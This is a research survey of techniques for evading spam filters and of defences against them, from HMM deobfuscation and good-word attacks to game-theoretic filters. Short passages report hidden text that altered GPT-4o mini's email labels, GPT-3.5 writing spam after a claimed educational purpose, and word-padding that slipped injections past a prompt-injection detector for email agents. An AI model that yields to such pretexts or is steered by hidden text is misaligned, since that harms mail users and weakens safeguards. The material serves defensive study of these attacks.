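A person who reads "m0rt*g*age" knows that the spammer meant "mortgage". In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (2005), Lee and Ng tried to recover such disguised words automatically. Hand-written patterns were hard to maintain and easy to evade. A rule generator used with SpamAssassin missed 6 of the 12 disguised spellings Lee and Ng listed.

A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of visible symbols as the product of a sequence of hidden states. In this case the symbols are the characters the spammer typed, and the states are the letters of the words he had in mind. Lee and Ng arranged a dictionary of 45,475 words as a tree, in which words that begin alike share a branch, with one state for each letter on the tree. From any letter, the model allows the spammer to do three things:

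- go on to the next letter and type a character for it, such as "0" for "o"
- stay where he is and type an extra character, such as an asterisk
- go on to the next letter and type nothing, which leaves a letter out.

To produce "m0rt*g*age", the spammer types "m", "0", "r" and "t", stays on the "t" to add an asterisk, types "g", stays on the "g" to add another, and finishes with "a", "g" and "e".

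Let f(X) be how often words that begin with the letters up to state X occur in a large collection of email. Leaving aside omitted letters and the ends of words, the probabilities of moving through the tree are

P(stay at X) = 1 − η

P(go from X to the next letter Y) = η × f(Y) / f(X)

where η sets how rare extra characters are. Common words therefore get a higher probability than rare ones. The chance that the spammer types the character O for the letter X is

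P(O | X) = exp[Σ λₖ sₖ(O, X)] / Σ exp[Σ λₖ sₖ(O′, X)]

where the outer sum in the denominator runs over all characters O′. Each sₖ measures a kind of similarity: whether the characters are the same, whether they look alike in the Arial font, and whether they sound alike, as in "Sialis" for "Cialis". Lee and Ng learned the weights λₖ from only 160 lines of spam, which they had matched letter by letter with the intended text. Because the model scores similarity instead of memorising substitutions, it can accept "<" for "c" even if no spammer in the training set had used it.

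Given typed text o, the program looks for the letter sequence x that maximizes P(x) × P(o | x). It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best sequence without trying every one.

On 606 lines of real spam, the program recovered 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8 percent. It did best on inserted characters (96 percent) and worst on substitutions (91 percent). In an informal test it recognised 59 of 60 spellings of "viagra" and turned the other, "viaverga", into "via verge". Simple features accounted for most of the 93.8 percent. Checking only whether characters were the same gave 86.7 percent, and modelling the random characters that spammers insert raised this to 93.1 percent. Comparing shapes and sounds added less than one percentage point.

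The program also replaced words that were not in its dictionary with words that were, so "kournikova" became "our nikolai". A second version could produce words outside the dictionary, but it recovered only 92.0 percent of the disguised words. Lee and Ng thought the first version was adequate for spam filtering because most spam words are in the dictionary. They also never saw it turn an innocent unfamiliar word into a spam word. They measured how many words it recovered, but not how much more spam a filter would catch.

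Detecting that someone has disguised a word is hard, even without working out which word it was, because ordinary email is full of misspellings, emoticons and strange web addresses that look much like disguises. Lee and Ng trained a classifier on features such as the number of unknown words and of odd characters inside words, and it classified only 70 percent of single lines correctly. A version based on hidden Markov models reached 84 percent.

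The larger practical problem was speed. The program processed 240 characters a second, so a 2,400-character message took ten seconds. Sharma and Lewis, in *Exploiting Spammer’s Tactics of Obfuscations for Better Corporate Level Spam Filtering* (2006), considered this too slow for company mail. They worked for Proofpoint, which sells email filtering, and went back to detection, but compared each word with a list of 727 words that spammers often disguised. Their measure ignores the order of letters. It divides the number of letters two words share by the total number in both, counting each shared letter only once in the total. "Mrogtgae" therefore matches "mortgage" perfectly, while "mortal" scores 5/9.

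Sharma and Lewis passed the detector's result to the main filter as one more feature, and the filter learned how much weight to give it, rather than blocking every message that contained a disguised word. In their own test on 400,000 spam and 112,000 legitimate messages, this halved the number of missed spam messages with almost no increase in false positives. Their list left out words of four letters or fewer, such as "cash" and "free". Lee, Jeong and Choi, in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, instead made the original model smaller by grouping states that produce characters with the same probabilities.

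### Hidden text since 2024

Invisible text is still common. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, monitored it from March 2024 to July 2025 and called it "hidden text salting". The group found hidden text most often in the body of an email, but also in HTML attachments, headers, and the preheader, the line of preview text that appears after the subject in an inbox. One phishing email, a message that impersonates a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money, claimed to come from a health insurer and had a preheader about soup recipes.

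Senders hide the text with CSS, the language that controls the appearance of a web page or email. They set the font size to zero, match the text's colour to the background, make the text transparent, switch off its display, or put it in a box with no width. Some split brand names with zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, much as spammers split "millionaire" with HTML comments in 2003. In one English email, hidden French words led Microsoft's filtering service to misidentify the language.

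Talos also tested whether hidden text could mislead a language model. It gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the full HTML source of a phishing email about an expiring password. Adding a little hidden text changed the model's label for the message from "neutral" to "positive". Other hidden text changed a second label from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". The test used one email and one model, and it changed two labels rather than the verdict of a working filter. The attack depends on giving the model the raw source. Talos recommends removing invisible text before passing an email to the model, as Graham-Cumming advised in 2003. Cisco sells email security, and the article ends by offering a free trial.

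Hidden content alone does not prove that a message is spam. Talos found it much more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but its search also counted tracking images and layouts that adapt to screen size, both of which legitimate senders use.

Independent figures come from Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, who inspected 386 phishing emails that people in France had reported in 2024. Text in images was the most common technique, at 47 percent. The descendants of the 2003 tricks were less common:

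| Technique | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Base64, an encoding that turns text into unreadable strings | 31.2% |
| Different content in the plain-text and HTML versions | 21.0% |
| Invisible meaningful text, such as news or Wikipedia passages | 15.3% |
| Long invisible random strings | 15.1% |
| Words split by HTML tags | 4.2% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 0.3% |

The sample is small, and because it consists of emails that users reported, it may overrepresent phishing that got past a filter. When Dalmiere and colleagues ran the emails through SpamAssassin, those with Base64 tended to get lower spam scores, while those with badly broken HTML (28.8 percent of the total) tended to get higher ones.

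*Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) points out that changes to the visible text can alert the recipient, whereas HTML and CSS let a sender produce endless versions of a message that look the same. That may be why only one of the 386 emails used look-alike characters.

The practice appears to be widespread. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million attacks with hidden text since April 2026 in a single campaign that promised shoppers rewards and gift cards, although Barracuda, like Cisco, sells email security. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of 2.9 million phishing emails, states that such emails "routinely embed invisible text". Before analysing the messages with a language model, the researchers removed this text by deleting elements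 marked as hidden or not to be displayed. That rule would miss text with a font size of zero or white letters on a white background.

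## Adding innocent words to spam, 2003 to 2007

A spammer can leave the sales pitch alone and try to outweigh it by adding other words to the message. In a linear filter, adding n words with an average weight of w̄ changes the score by about n × w̄. The score falls only if w̄ is negative, so the added words must on average be more typical of ham than of spam.

Adding words picked at random from a dictionary usually does little to get spam past a filter. Most of these words are rare in ordinary email, so the filter has little evidence that they are innocent. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, point out that spammers had made random words even less useful by filling their mail with them. Legitimate writers use a fairly small vocabulary, so a random dictionary word was more likely to have appeared in spam.

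### Ten thousand messages to one man

In 2004 Graham-Cumming tested both random and chosen words on his own filter, POPFile. When he added random words to a short spam, the filter delivered only 0.04 percent of the altered messages.

He then tried an active attack, putting a web bug in each test message to show him which ones got through. Whenever one did, he trained a second filter on its random words. The BBC called this second filter "evil" in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through.

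"Berkshire" and "Marriott" were among the words that worked. A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on the Python mailing list, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Such words would help little against anyone else's filter. To repeat the attack on a million people, a spammer would have to send ten billion test messages, and would learn nothing from users who blocked remote images. Wittel and Wu thought the attack might still be worthwhile against a large group of people who shared one filter.

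*spam classification breaker* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) quotes the programmer Skip Montanaro, who objected that the test messages were unnecessary. A spammer could take good words from whatever the target had published online, and programs that collected email addresses from web pages could save a few words from each page at the same time. Another contributor had "very rarely" seen a simpler version, in which the spammer replied to one of the target's posts on a public mailing list and quoted all of it. This would get past the filter, but it cost far more than sending one message to millions of addresses, and the contributor doubted that it would sell much.

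### Common words against two filters

Wittel and Wu tested whether common English words would work better than random ones. They trained SpamBayes and CRM114 on mail drawn from 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, and chose a spam that both filters caught easily, an offer to erase spyware that consisted of one sentence and a link. For each number of added words, they made 1,000 versions of it, taking the words from either a full dictionary or a list of common words with the spammy ones removed.

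CRM114 caught every version, and the common words even tended to raise its spam scores. Wittel and Wu suspected that some sequences of common words looked like spam to it, which is plausible because CRM114 scores phrases as well as single words. SpamBayes did much worse:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
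| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little. When 100 common words were added, it still classified 735 of the 1,000 versions as ham.

In Wittel and Wu's test, adding 50 common words moved nearly all the spam messages into SpamBayes's "unsure" band, and adding 100 made most of them count as ham. Graham-Cumming later overstated this result when he wrote that 50 words were enough to get a spam past the filter. He also reported a complaint that the test messages had very few headers. Most statistical filters rely heavily on headers, and more of them would have given SpamBayes more evidence of spam for the added words to outweigh. All the test messages were versions of one very short spam,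 and Wittel and Wu called for a larger trial.

### Lowd and Meek's study of Hotmail

In 2005, Lowd and Meek published a much larger study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using mail that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users had received in the first eight days of that month. The filters used almost 290,000 features, including words from the subject and body and properties of the headers. Because each user had labelled only a few messages, Lowd and Meek trained shared filters instead of personal ones.

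They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression. Both are linear filters, but naive Bayes calculates each token's weight separately, while a maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to best predict the labels of the training messages.

Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail. No provider would accept that rate, but some of the errors came from users who had labelled messages wrongly or disagreed about what counted as spam. Lowering the limit to 5 percent made the filters easier to attack. At 10 percent, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes.

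To compare the two filters' weights, Lowd and Meek rescaled them so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words have an average weight of w̄, the spammer needs about 1/|w̄| of them.

### Three ways to guess good words

Lowd and Meek first tested passive attacks, with three kinds of word list:

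- random words from a dictionary
- the most frequent words in ordinary English
- words with the highest frequency ratio, meaning that they were much more common in ordinary English than in spam.

They assumed that a spammer could not easily get other people's legitimate email, so they used public substitutes: Reuters news articles from 1987, written and spoken British English, and messages from Usenet discussion groups in 1992. Spam was easy to get, and they took theirs from a public archive.

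Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam to both filters. The other lists did lower the score, and the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through was as follows:

| Source of ordinary English | Frequent words: naive Bayes | Frequent words: maximum entropy | Frequency ratio: naive Bayes | Frequency ratio: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
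| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

The frequency ratio works well because naive Bayes weights words in much the same way, by comparing how common each word is in ham and in spam. The best results were 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Reuters was the best source against one filter and the worst against the other. A spammer who did not know which filter he faced would have done best with spoken English, needing up to 256 words.

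### Finding good words by testing

Lowd and Meek then tested active attacks, in which the attacker could query the filter. With Graham-Cumming's method, the attacker learned almost nothing unless some random group of words got a message through. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by first finding a message so close to the threshold that a single word could change its classification.

The attacker starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. He changes the accepted message one word at a time, first removing the words that do not occur in the spam and then adding the spam's words. At some point the filter starts to block the message. The versions just before and after that point differ by only one word, so one is barely ham and the other barely spam.

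In the First-N procedure, the spammer adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely-spam message. If the filter now accepts the message, the word is good. He stops when he has N good words.

The Best-N procedure looks for the N good words with the strongest weights:

1. The attacker finds good words as before. He also adds dictionary words to the barely-ham message, and any word that gets it blocked is a spammy word.
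2. He adds one spammy word to the barely-spam message, and then tries each good word with it. If the filter accepts the message, the good word outweighs the spammy one.
3. If the good words that passed this test, together with any he has already chosen, number fewer than N, they must all be among the best N. He keeps them and goes on searching among the weaker words. Otherwise he discards the weaker words.
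4. He repeats this with other spammy words until he has N good words. If ten spammy words in a row make no difference, he fills the remaining places from the good words still under consideration.

Lowd and Meek ran both procedures 100 times against each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. Getting half of the blocked spam through took these numbers of added words, with the number of queries in brackets:

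| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether so many queries are worthwhile depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. In another paper that year, they proved limits on the number of queries for a related problem.

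### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

The average good word had almost the same weight in both filters, −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maximum entropy, but the strongest good words had very different weights. The best one had a weight of −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy. Adding that one word could lower a typical spam's score in the maximum entropy filter by almost two thirds of the amount needed to get it through.

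A maximum entropy filter can put a lot of weight on a few words that separate the training messages well. This makes it more accurate as long as spammers don't use those words. A spammer who can test words will find them, but one who is guessing is unlikely to guess many of them, which is why naive Bayes was, if anything, easier to defeat with a passive attack.

Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attackers then needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have made it more robust but less accurate on ordinary spam.

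### Retraining and its condition

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was to retrain the filter often so that words spammers overuse stop counting as good. To test it, they took the spam in half of their test messages and added good words to each message, one word at a time, until it got through. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message as it was. They then retrained the filters with these messages included, copying them several times to give them more weight, and measured the results on the other half.

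Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 62.5 percent less spam with First-N words added and 87.2 percent less with Best-N words added. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99.7 percent less in both cases. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and usually slightly more.

The recovery is impressive, but the experiment did not include an attacker who looked for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words. The First-N procedure often found 100 good words in fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker could send many queries at once, so a provider that retrained its filter once a month could easily have fallen behind.

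They were less hopeful about other defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contained many good words. A filter could give random answers to some messages, but an attacker could repeat his queries and average the results, and the random answers would themselves be mistakes.

### Repeating one word

POPFile scored every occurrence of a word separately, so spammers could make even a slightly good word useful by repeating it. SpamBayes and DSPAM counted only whether a word appeared in a message.

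Guillion and Graham-Cumming took a drug advertisement that POPFile had given a spam probability of 0.9998 and added the word "one" to it 1,000 times. POPFile gave "one" a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam, so each occurrence lowered the message's log-odds of spam by ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14. The original log-odds were only 8.7, and the thousand repetitions lowered them by about 143. POPFile then rated the message almost certainly legitimate. About 61 repetitions would have been enough to make it rate the message more likely ham than spam.

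Spammers did not need to know anything about the recipient. In the mail of several long-time POPFile users, between 50 and 80 percent of the 100 most common English words that the filter counted were at least weak evidence that a message was legitimate, so a spammer who picked one at random would more often than not pick a word that helped. Filters could easily stop the attack by limiting how many times a word could count in one message or by ignoring words with probabilities close to 0.5.

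### Replacing words with synonyms

Long blocks of added words can themselves reveal that a message is spam. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues replaced the spammy words instead. Bowers had shown in 2003 that replacing such words by hand lowered a message's spam score, and Karlberger's group wanted to automate the process.

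Their program used a copy of SpamAssassin, trained on about 30,000 messages, to find every word in a spam message whose spam probability was above a set limit, such as 60 percent. It looked up each of these words in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and used two language-processing tools to identify the word's part of speech and intended sense. It then replaced the word with the synonym that had the lowest spam probability.

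This works only if the recipient's filter judges words much as the spammer's copy does. Karlberger and colleagues found some evidence that it would in three archives of spam from 2006, where about 80 percent of the 100 most common tokens in one month were also among the 100 most common in another. This suggests that different users' filters would learn similar bad words, but it is weaker evidence that they would learn similar good words.

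They tested 100 spam messages, after removing all the headers except the subject line. DSPAM missed 25 of the original messages and 53 of the rewritten ones. The increase was smaller for SpamAssassin, from 25 to 31, and for Gmail, from 15 to 23. SpamAssassin also checked links against a list of known spam sites, and one listed link could be enough to block a message whatever its wording. Its Bayesian component alone was much easier to evade. That component gave its highest spam score to 30 percent of the original messages, but to only 2 percent after the most aggressive rewriting, which also disguised some letters.

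The program found no synonym for 23 percent of the words it tried to replace, including brand names such as "Viagra". It also made some strange substitutions, turning "link" into "nexus", "go" into "locomote", and, in one diet advertisement, "weight loss results" into "weight passing results". Karlberger and colleagues suggested that a spammer could generate several versions and pick one that read well, which is little work for a message sent to millions of people.

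### The dispute over practical importance

Graham-Cumming had noticed that vendors of Bayesian filters played down the threat from added words, while their competitors played it up. Ved Prakash, the chief scientist of Cloudmark, claimed that spammers could get a message past a Bayesian filter by adding random legitimate words. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, admitted that such tricks were very common in spam.

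Graham-Cumming published successful attacks on a Bayesian filter he had written. In 2006 he concluded that adding random words did not work, that adding carefully chosen words sometimes did, and that active attacks were very effective but easy to prevent by making sure that spammers got no feedback. Lowd and Meek, by contrast, concluded that "no spam filter is safe".

Much of this disagreement comes from the kind of filter each had in mind. Graham-Cumming attacked a personal filter, where a spammer had to learn one person's vocabulary and the user could cut off his feedback by blocking web bugs. Lowd and Meek attacked a shared filter at a large provider, where a spammer could get feedback without web bugs by testing messages on his own account.

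None of these studies measured how much real spam got through because of added words. The popularity of word salad is weak evidence that it worked, since adding words took almost no effort and spammers might have done it whether or not it helped. The experiments do show that Prakash was mostly wrong about random words, and that Graham was too confident that good words had to be personal.

### Neural and language-model filters

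Researchers have since tried the same attacks on neural networks, which take account of word order and context. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to recognise spam in the Enron collection, which contains the mail of the company's employees. They found their good words by attacking a simpler filter. From the words that did most to change its verdict, they kept only those that never occurred in spam, which left 11, including "kaminski" and "enrononline". They added these to spam messages either as a bare list or worked into a sentence, and recorded the percentage of spam that each model missed:

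| Position of the added text | GPT-2, list | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, list | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Beginning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After the first sentence | 32.8 | 49.8 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| After the third sentence | 10.2 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 5.0 |
| End | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to the way language models use earlier text to interpret what follows, but the cause may be simpler. Their models read only the first 32 tokens of each message, and a token can be just part of a word. Eleven unusual names would take up most of that space, so when the names came first, the model may have received little or none of the advertisement. When the names came at the end, the model would often not have received them. The results are therefore weak evidence about filters that read whole messages.

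*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) tested six neural filters on Enron mail. The filters started at 97 to 99 percent accuracy, and replacing the most telling words with synonyms lowered it by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Many of the chosen words had no synonym, so the messages changed little. Adding an innocent sentence to each spam left five filters between 91 and 98 percent accurate. The paper gives 59 percent for the sixth, but also states that all six resisted this attack well, so that figure may be a mistake.

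The filters did far worse on 1,000 messages written by GPT-3.5, half of them spam. The model refused a plain request for spam, but complied when told it was for educational purposes. DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large body of general text, classified 71 percent of the messages correctly. The other five filters classified between 32 and 46 percent correctly, which is worse than guessing. These scores cover both spam and legitimate mail, all in a style the filters had not been trained on, so they show how poorly the filters handled unfamiliar writing more than how well a spammer could evade them.

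Good words also work against a newer kind of email filter. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tests a linear detector for prompt injection, in which an email contains instructions meant to hijack an AI assistant that reads it. Repeating the words with the most negative weights, such as "please", "creative" and "minutes", caused the detector to miss attacks. Adding the most innocent-looking emails helped the attacks only modestly, and adding random legitimate email did not help. Changes of wording mattered much less when the detector also compared the email with the user's request and the assistant's output. When the researchers replaced three telltale strings in 500 attacks, the share that this version caught fell from 92.8 to 91.6 percent, while the share caught by a version that relied on text and fixed rules fell from 82.4 to 55.4 percent.

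## Classification as a game between filter and spammer, 2004

A filter that learns from recent mail can learn a trick only after spammers have used it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed predicting the spammer's next move and building the filter to counter it. Their paper, *Adversarial Classification*, appeared in August 2004, a year before Lowd and Meek published their tests on Hotmail users' mail. It described filtering as a game between two players, each with their own gains and costs. Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, call this the first attempt to analyse such problems mathematically.

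### Drift and reaction

Machine learning already had methods for concept drift, in which patterns in the data change over time. Christmas gift offers become common every December whatever filters people use, and a program can adjust by giving recent examples more weight. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that these methods allowed for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier. Spammers drop a word because the filter has learned to block it, so updating the filter to fit past spam also changes the spam they send next.

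A spammer's reaction to a filter is more predictable than drift in the data. Anyone who knows the filter's weights, and how much the spammer loses by each change to a message, can calculate how he will rewrite it.

### The rules of the game

The spammer can turn a spam message x into another message, A(x), but he cannot alter ham. The filter sees only the result. Four quantities describe what the players gain and lose:

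- U_C(verdict, truth) is the filter's utility. It is positive for correct verdicts and negative for mistakes.
- Vᵢ is the cost of measuring feature i. In email it is close to zero, but in counter-terrorism measuring a feature may take many staff and expensive equipment.
- U_A(verdict, truth) is the spammer's utility. It is positive when his spam arrives, typically negative when the filter blocks it, and zero for other people's legitimate mail.
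- W(x, x′) is what it costs the spammer to change x into x′, added up over the separate changes. It can include the sales he loses by toning down his pitch.

The filter's aim is to maximise the average, over all mail, of

U_C(verdict on A(x), truth) − the sum of Vᵢ over the features measured

and the spammer's aim is to maximise the average of

U_A(verdict on A(x), truth) − W(x, A(x))

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only his own. Dalvi and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that an equilibrium always exists in one special case, where changing one given message into another either costs the spammer exactly one unit or is impossible. An algorithm can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of possible messages, but it needs the exact probability of each message, which neither player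 knows.

Dalvi and colleagues left open whether other versions of the game have an equilibrium. Searching for one is infeasible in general, because n yes-or-no features allow 2ⁿ different messages, and a filter can sort those messages in 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways. If a filter checks only whether each of five words is present, there are 32 possible messages and more than four billion possible filters. The researchers also objected that equilibrium strategies assume an opponent who plays perfectly, and that standard game theory offers no guidance when the opponent doesn't.

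The players therefore take turns. The filter begins as ordinary naive Bayes, trained on unaltered mail. The spammer then finds the best attack on that filter, and the filter changes to the best reply. Each player responds only to the other's last move, a scheme that *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes as "forward myopic". Most of the 2004 analysis covers a single move by each side.

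### The spammer's cheapest disguise

Before any attack, the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam exceed λ, the relative harm of a false positive. In terms of the utilities,

λ = [U_C(ham, ham) − U_C(spam, ham)] / [U_C(spam, spam) − U_C(ham, spam)]

The gap is the amount by which the naive Bayes score exceeds the threshold, ln λ.

If the gap is zero or less, the filter delivers the message and the spammer has no reason to touch it. Otherwise he needs changes that lower the score by at least the gap. Let gᵢ be the amount by which change i lowers the score, cᵢ its cost, and δᵢ a variable that is 1 if he makes the change and 0 if he doesn't. His problem is to

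minimise the sum of cᵢδᵢ, subject to the sum of gᵢδᵢ ≥ gap

The spammer can give each feature only one new value, so he can't replace the same word with two different synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. He uses it only if its cost is less than his gain from getting the message delivered, U_A(ham, spam) − U_A(spam, spam).

Suppose the gap is 2.4 and three changes are possible:

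| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 |

Change 1 is enough by itself, at a cost of 4. Changes 2 and 3 together also lower the score by 2.5 but cost only 2, so they are the best disguise. If delivery is worth less than 2 to the spammer, he leaves the message unchanged.

Choosing the changes is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of objects that a bag can carry. The three changes together would lower the score by 5.0, which is 2.6 more than necessary. The spammer can therefore leave out changes that lower the score by up to 2.6 in total, and he wants to leave out the set with the highest total cost. Leaving out change 1 saves 4, while leaving out changes 2 and 3 saves 2.

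Simple rules of thumb can miss the lowest-cost set of changes. With a gap of 2.6, a spammer who took the changes in order of gain per unit of cost would pick 2 and 3, fall 0.1 short, and have to add change 1, for a total cost of 6. Changes 1 and 2 alone would have closed the gap at a cost of 5. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

Dalvi and colleagues solved it approximately by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. They first rounded the gains to whole steps. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w steps using only the first i changes. It is zero if w is zero or less, and infinite if w is positive and no changes are left. In all other cases the spammer either skips change i or makes it:

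F(i, w) = the smaller of F(i − 1, w) and cᵢ + F(i − 1, w − gᵢ)

With steps of 0.1, the gap of 2.4 becomes 24 steps. The calculation then runs as follows:

- F(2, 24) = 4. Skipping change 2 leaves change 1 to do all the work for 4, while making it leaves 9 steps that only change 1 can cover, for a total of 5.
- F(2, 14) = 1, because change 2 covers 14 steps by itself.
- F(3, 24) = 2, the smaller of 4 (skipping change 3) and 1 + 1 (making it).

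The running time grows with the number of steps in the gap multiplied by the number of possible changes, and smaller steps can make the answer as exact as needed. The program can also skip a message if even the change with the best gain per unit of cost could not close the gap within the spammer's budget, because he will leave that message alone.

### The filter's reply

The attack changes only one of the probabilities that the filter uses. Ham is as common as before, and so is spam, but a given message x′ may now be more or less likely to be spam, because spammers have rewritten other messages into it or have stopped sending it. The filter therefore replaces P(x′ | spam) with

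P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x for which A(x) = x′

The message x′ itself belongs in the sum if the spammer would send it unaltered.

The example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose changes 2 and 3 each add a good word. The first word occurs in 5 percent of spam and 19 percent of ham, and the second in 10 percent of spam and 23 percent of ham, which gives gains of about 1.5 and 1.0. After adding both, the spammer has a message x′ that scores 0.1 below the threshold. Four original messages would have ended up as x′:

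| Original spam | Score relative to threshold | Frequency in spam, relative to x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Already contains both words | −0.1 | 1 |
| Lacks the second word | 0.9 | 0.90/0.10 = 9 |
| Lacks the first word | 1.4 | 0.95/0.05 = 19 |
| Lacks both | 2.4 | 9 × 19 = 171 |

The frequencies add up to 200, so x′ is 200 times as likely among the altered spam as it was before. Its score rises by ln 200, or 5.3, to 5.2 above the threshold. The good words no longer help, because a message that only just passes as ham looks like disguised spam.

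A filter cannot check every possible message to see which ones the spammer would turn into x′. Dalvi and colleagues shortened the search by proving that if the best disguise for a message involves several changes, a message that already has some of them would end up as the same x′. The filter can therefore undo one change at a time and ignore any that would not have been worth making. Adding up only the single changes gives a lower limit for the sum, which worked well enough in the experiments. In the example, this limit is 1 + 9 + 19 = 29, which still puts the message 3.3 above the threshold.

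The same formula makes the filter deliver some messages that look like undisguised spam. A spammer who could easily alter such a message would not send it unaltered, so P_A is zero and the filter delivers it. This helps legitimate messages that resemble spam get through.

### Tests on two collections

Dalvi and colleagues used two collections of email. Ling-Spam, with 481 spam messages, was the linguistics mailing-list collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. Email-Data contained 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones, all of them about conferences or jobs. They gave the spammer 20 units of utility for each spam delivered and tried three kinds of attack:

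- He could add words at a cost of 1 each, which allowed about 20 words.
- He could add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, which allowed about 200 characters.
- He could replace words with synonyms from the WordNet database at a cost of 1 each.

The filter gained 1 for each correct verdict and lost 1 for each spam it missed. Blocking a legitimate message cost it 10, 100 or 1,000. These are the results on Ling-Spam, with the number of missed spam messages followed by the number of blocked legitimate ones:

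| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, cost per character | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, cost per character | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
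| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

Naive Bayes missed every spam message when the spammer could add words. The adversary-aware classifier, the filter with the revised probabilities, missed 93 at the lowest penalty, almost the same as the 94 that naive Bayes missed without an attack. It reversed almost all the damage from the added words, but hardly improved on naive Bayes's results for undisguised spam. When the spammer used synonyms instead, it reversed a little over three quarters of the damage.

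On Email-Data, where more than half the mail was spam, the attacks pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero. The adversary-aware classifier still caught a large share of the spam and misclassified little legitimate mail. When Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data to imitate ordinary drift, the results were only slightly worse. Each filtering decision took less than 5 milliseconds.

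Twenty words would probably not have worked so well outside Ling-Spam. All the ham in Ling-Spam came from one mailing list on one subject, so linguistics terms were unusually strong evidence that a message was legitimate. In Lowd and Meek's Hotmail tests, even the most effective list needed 29 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes.

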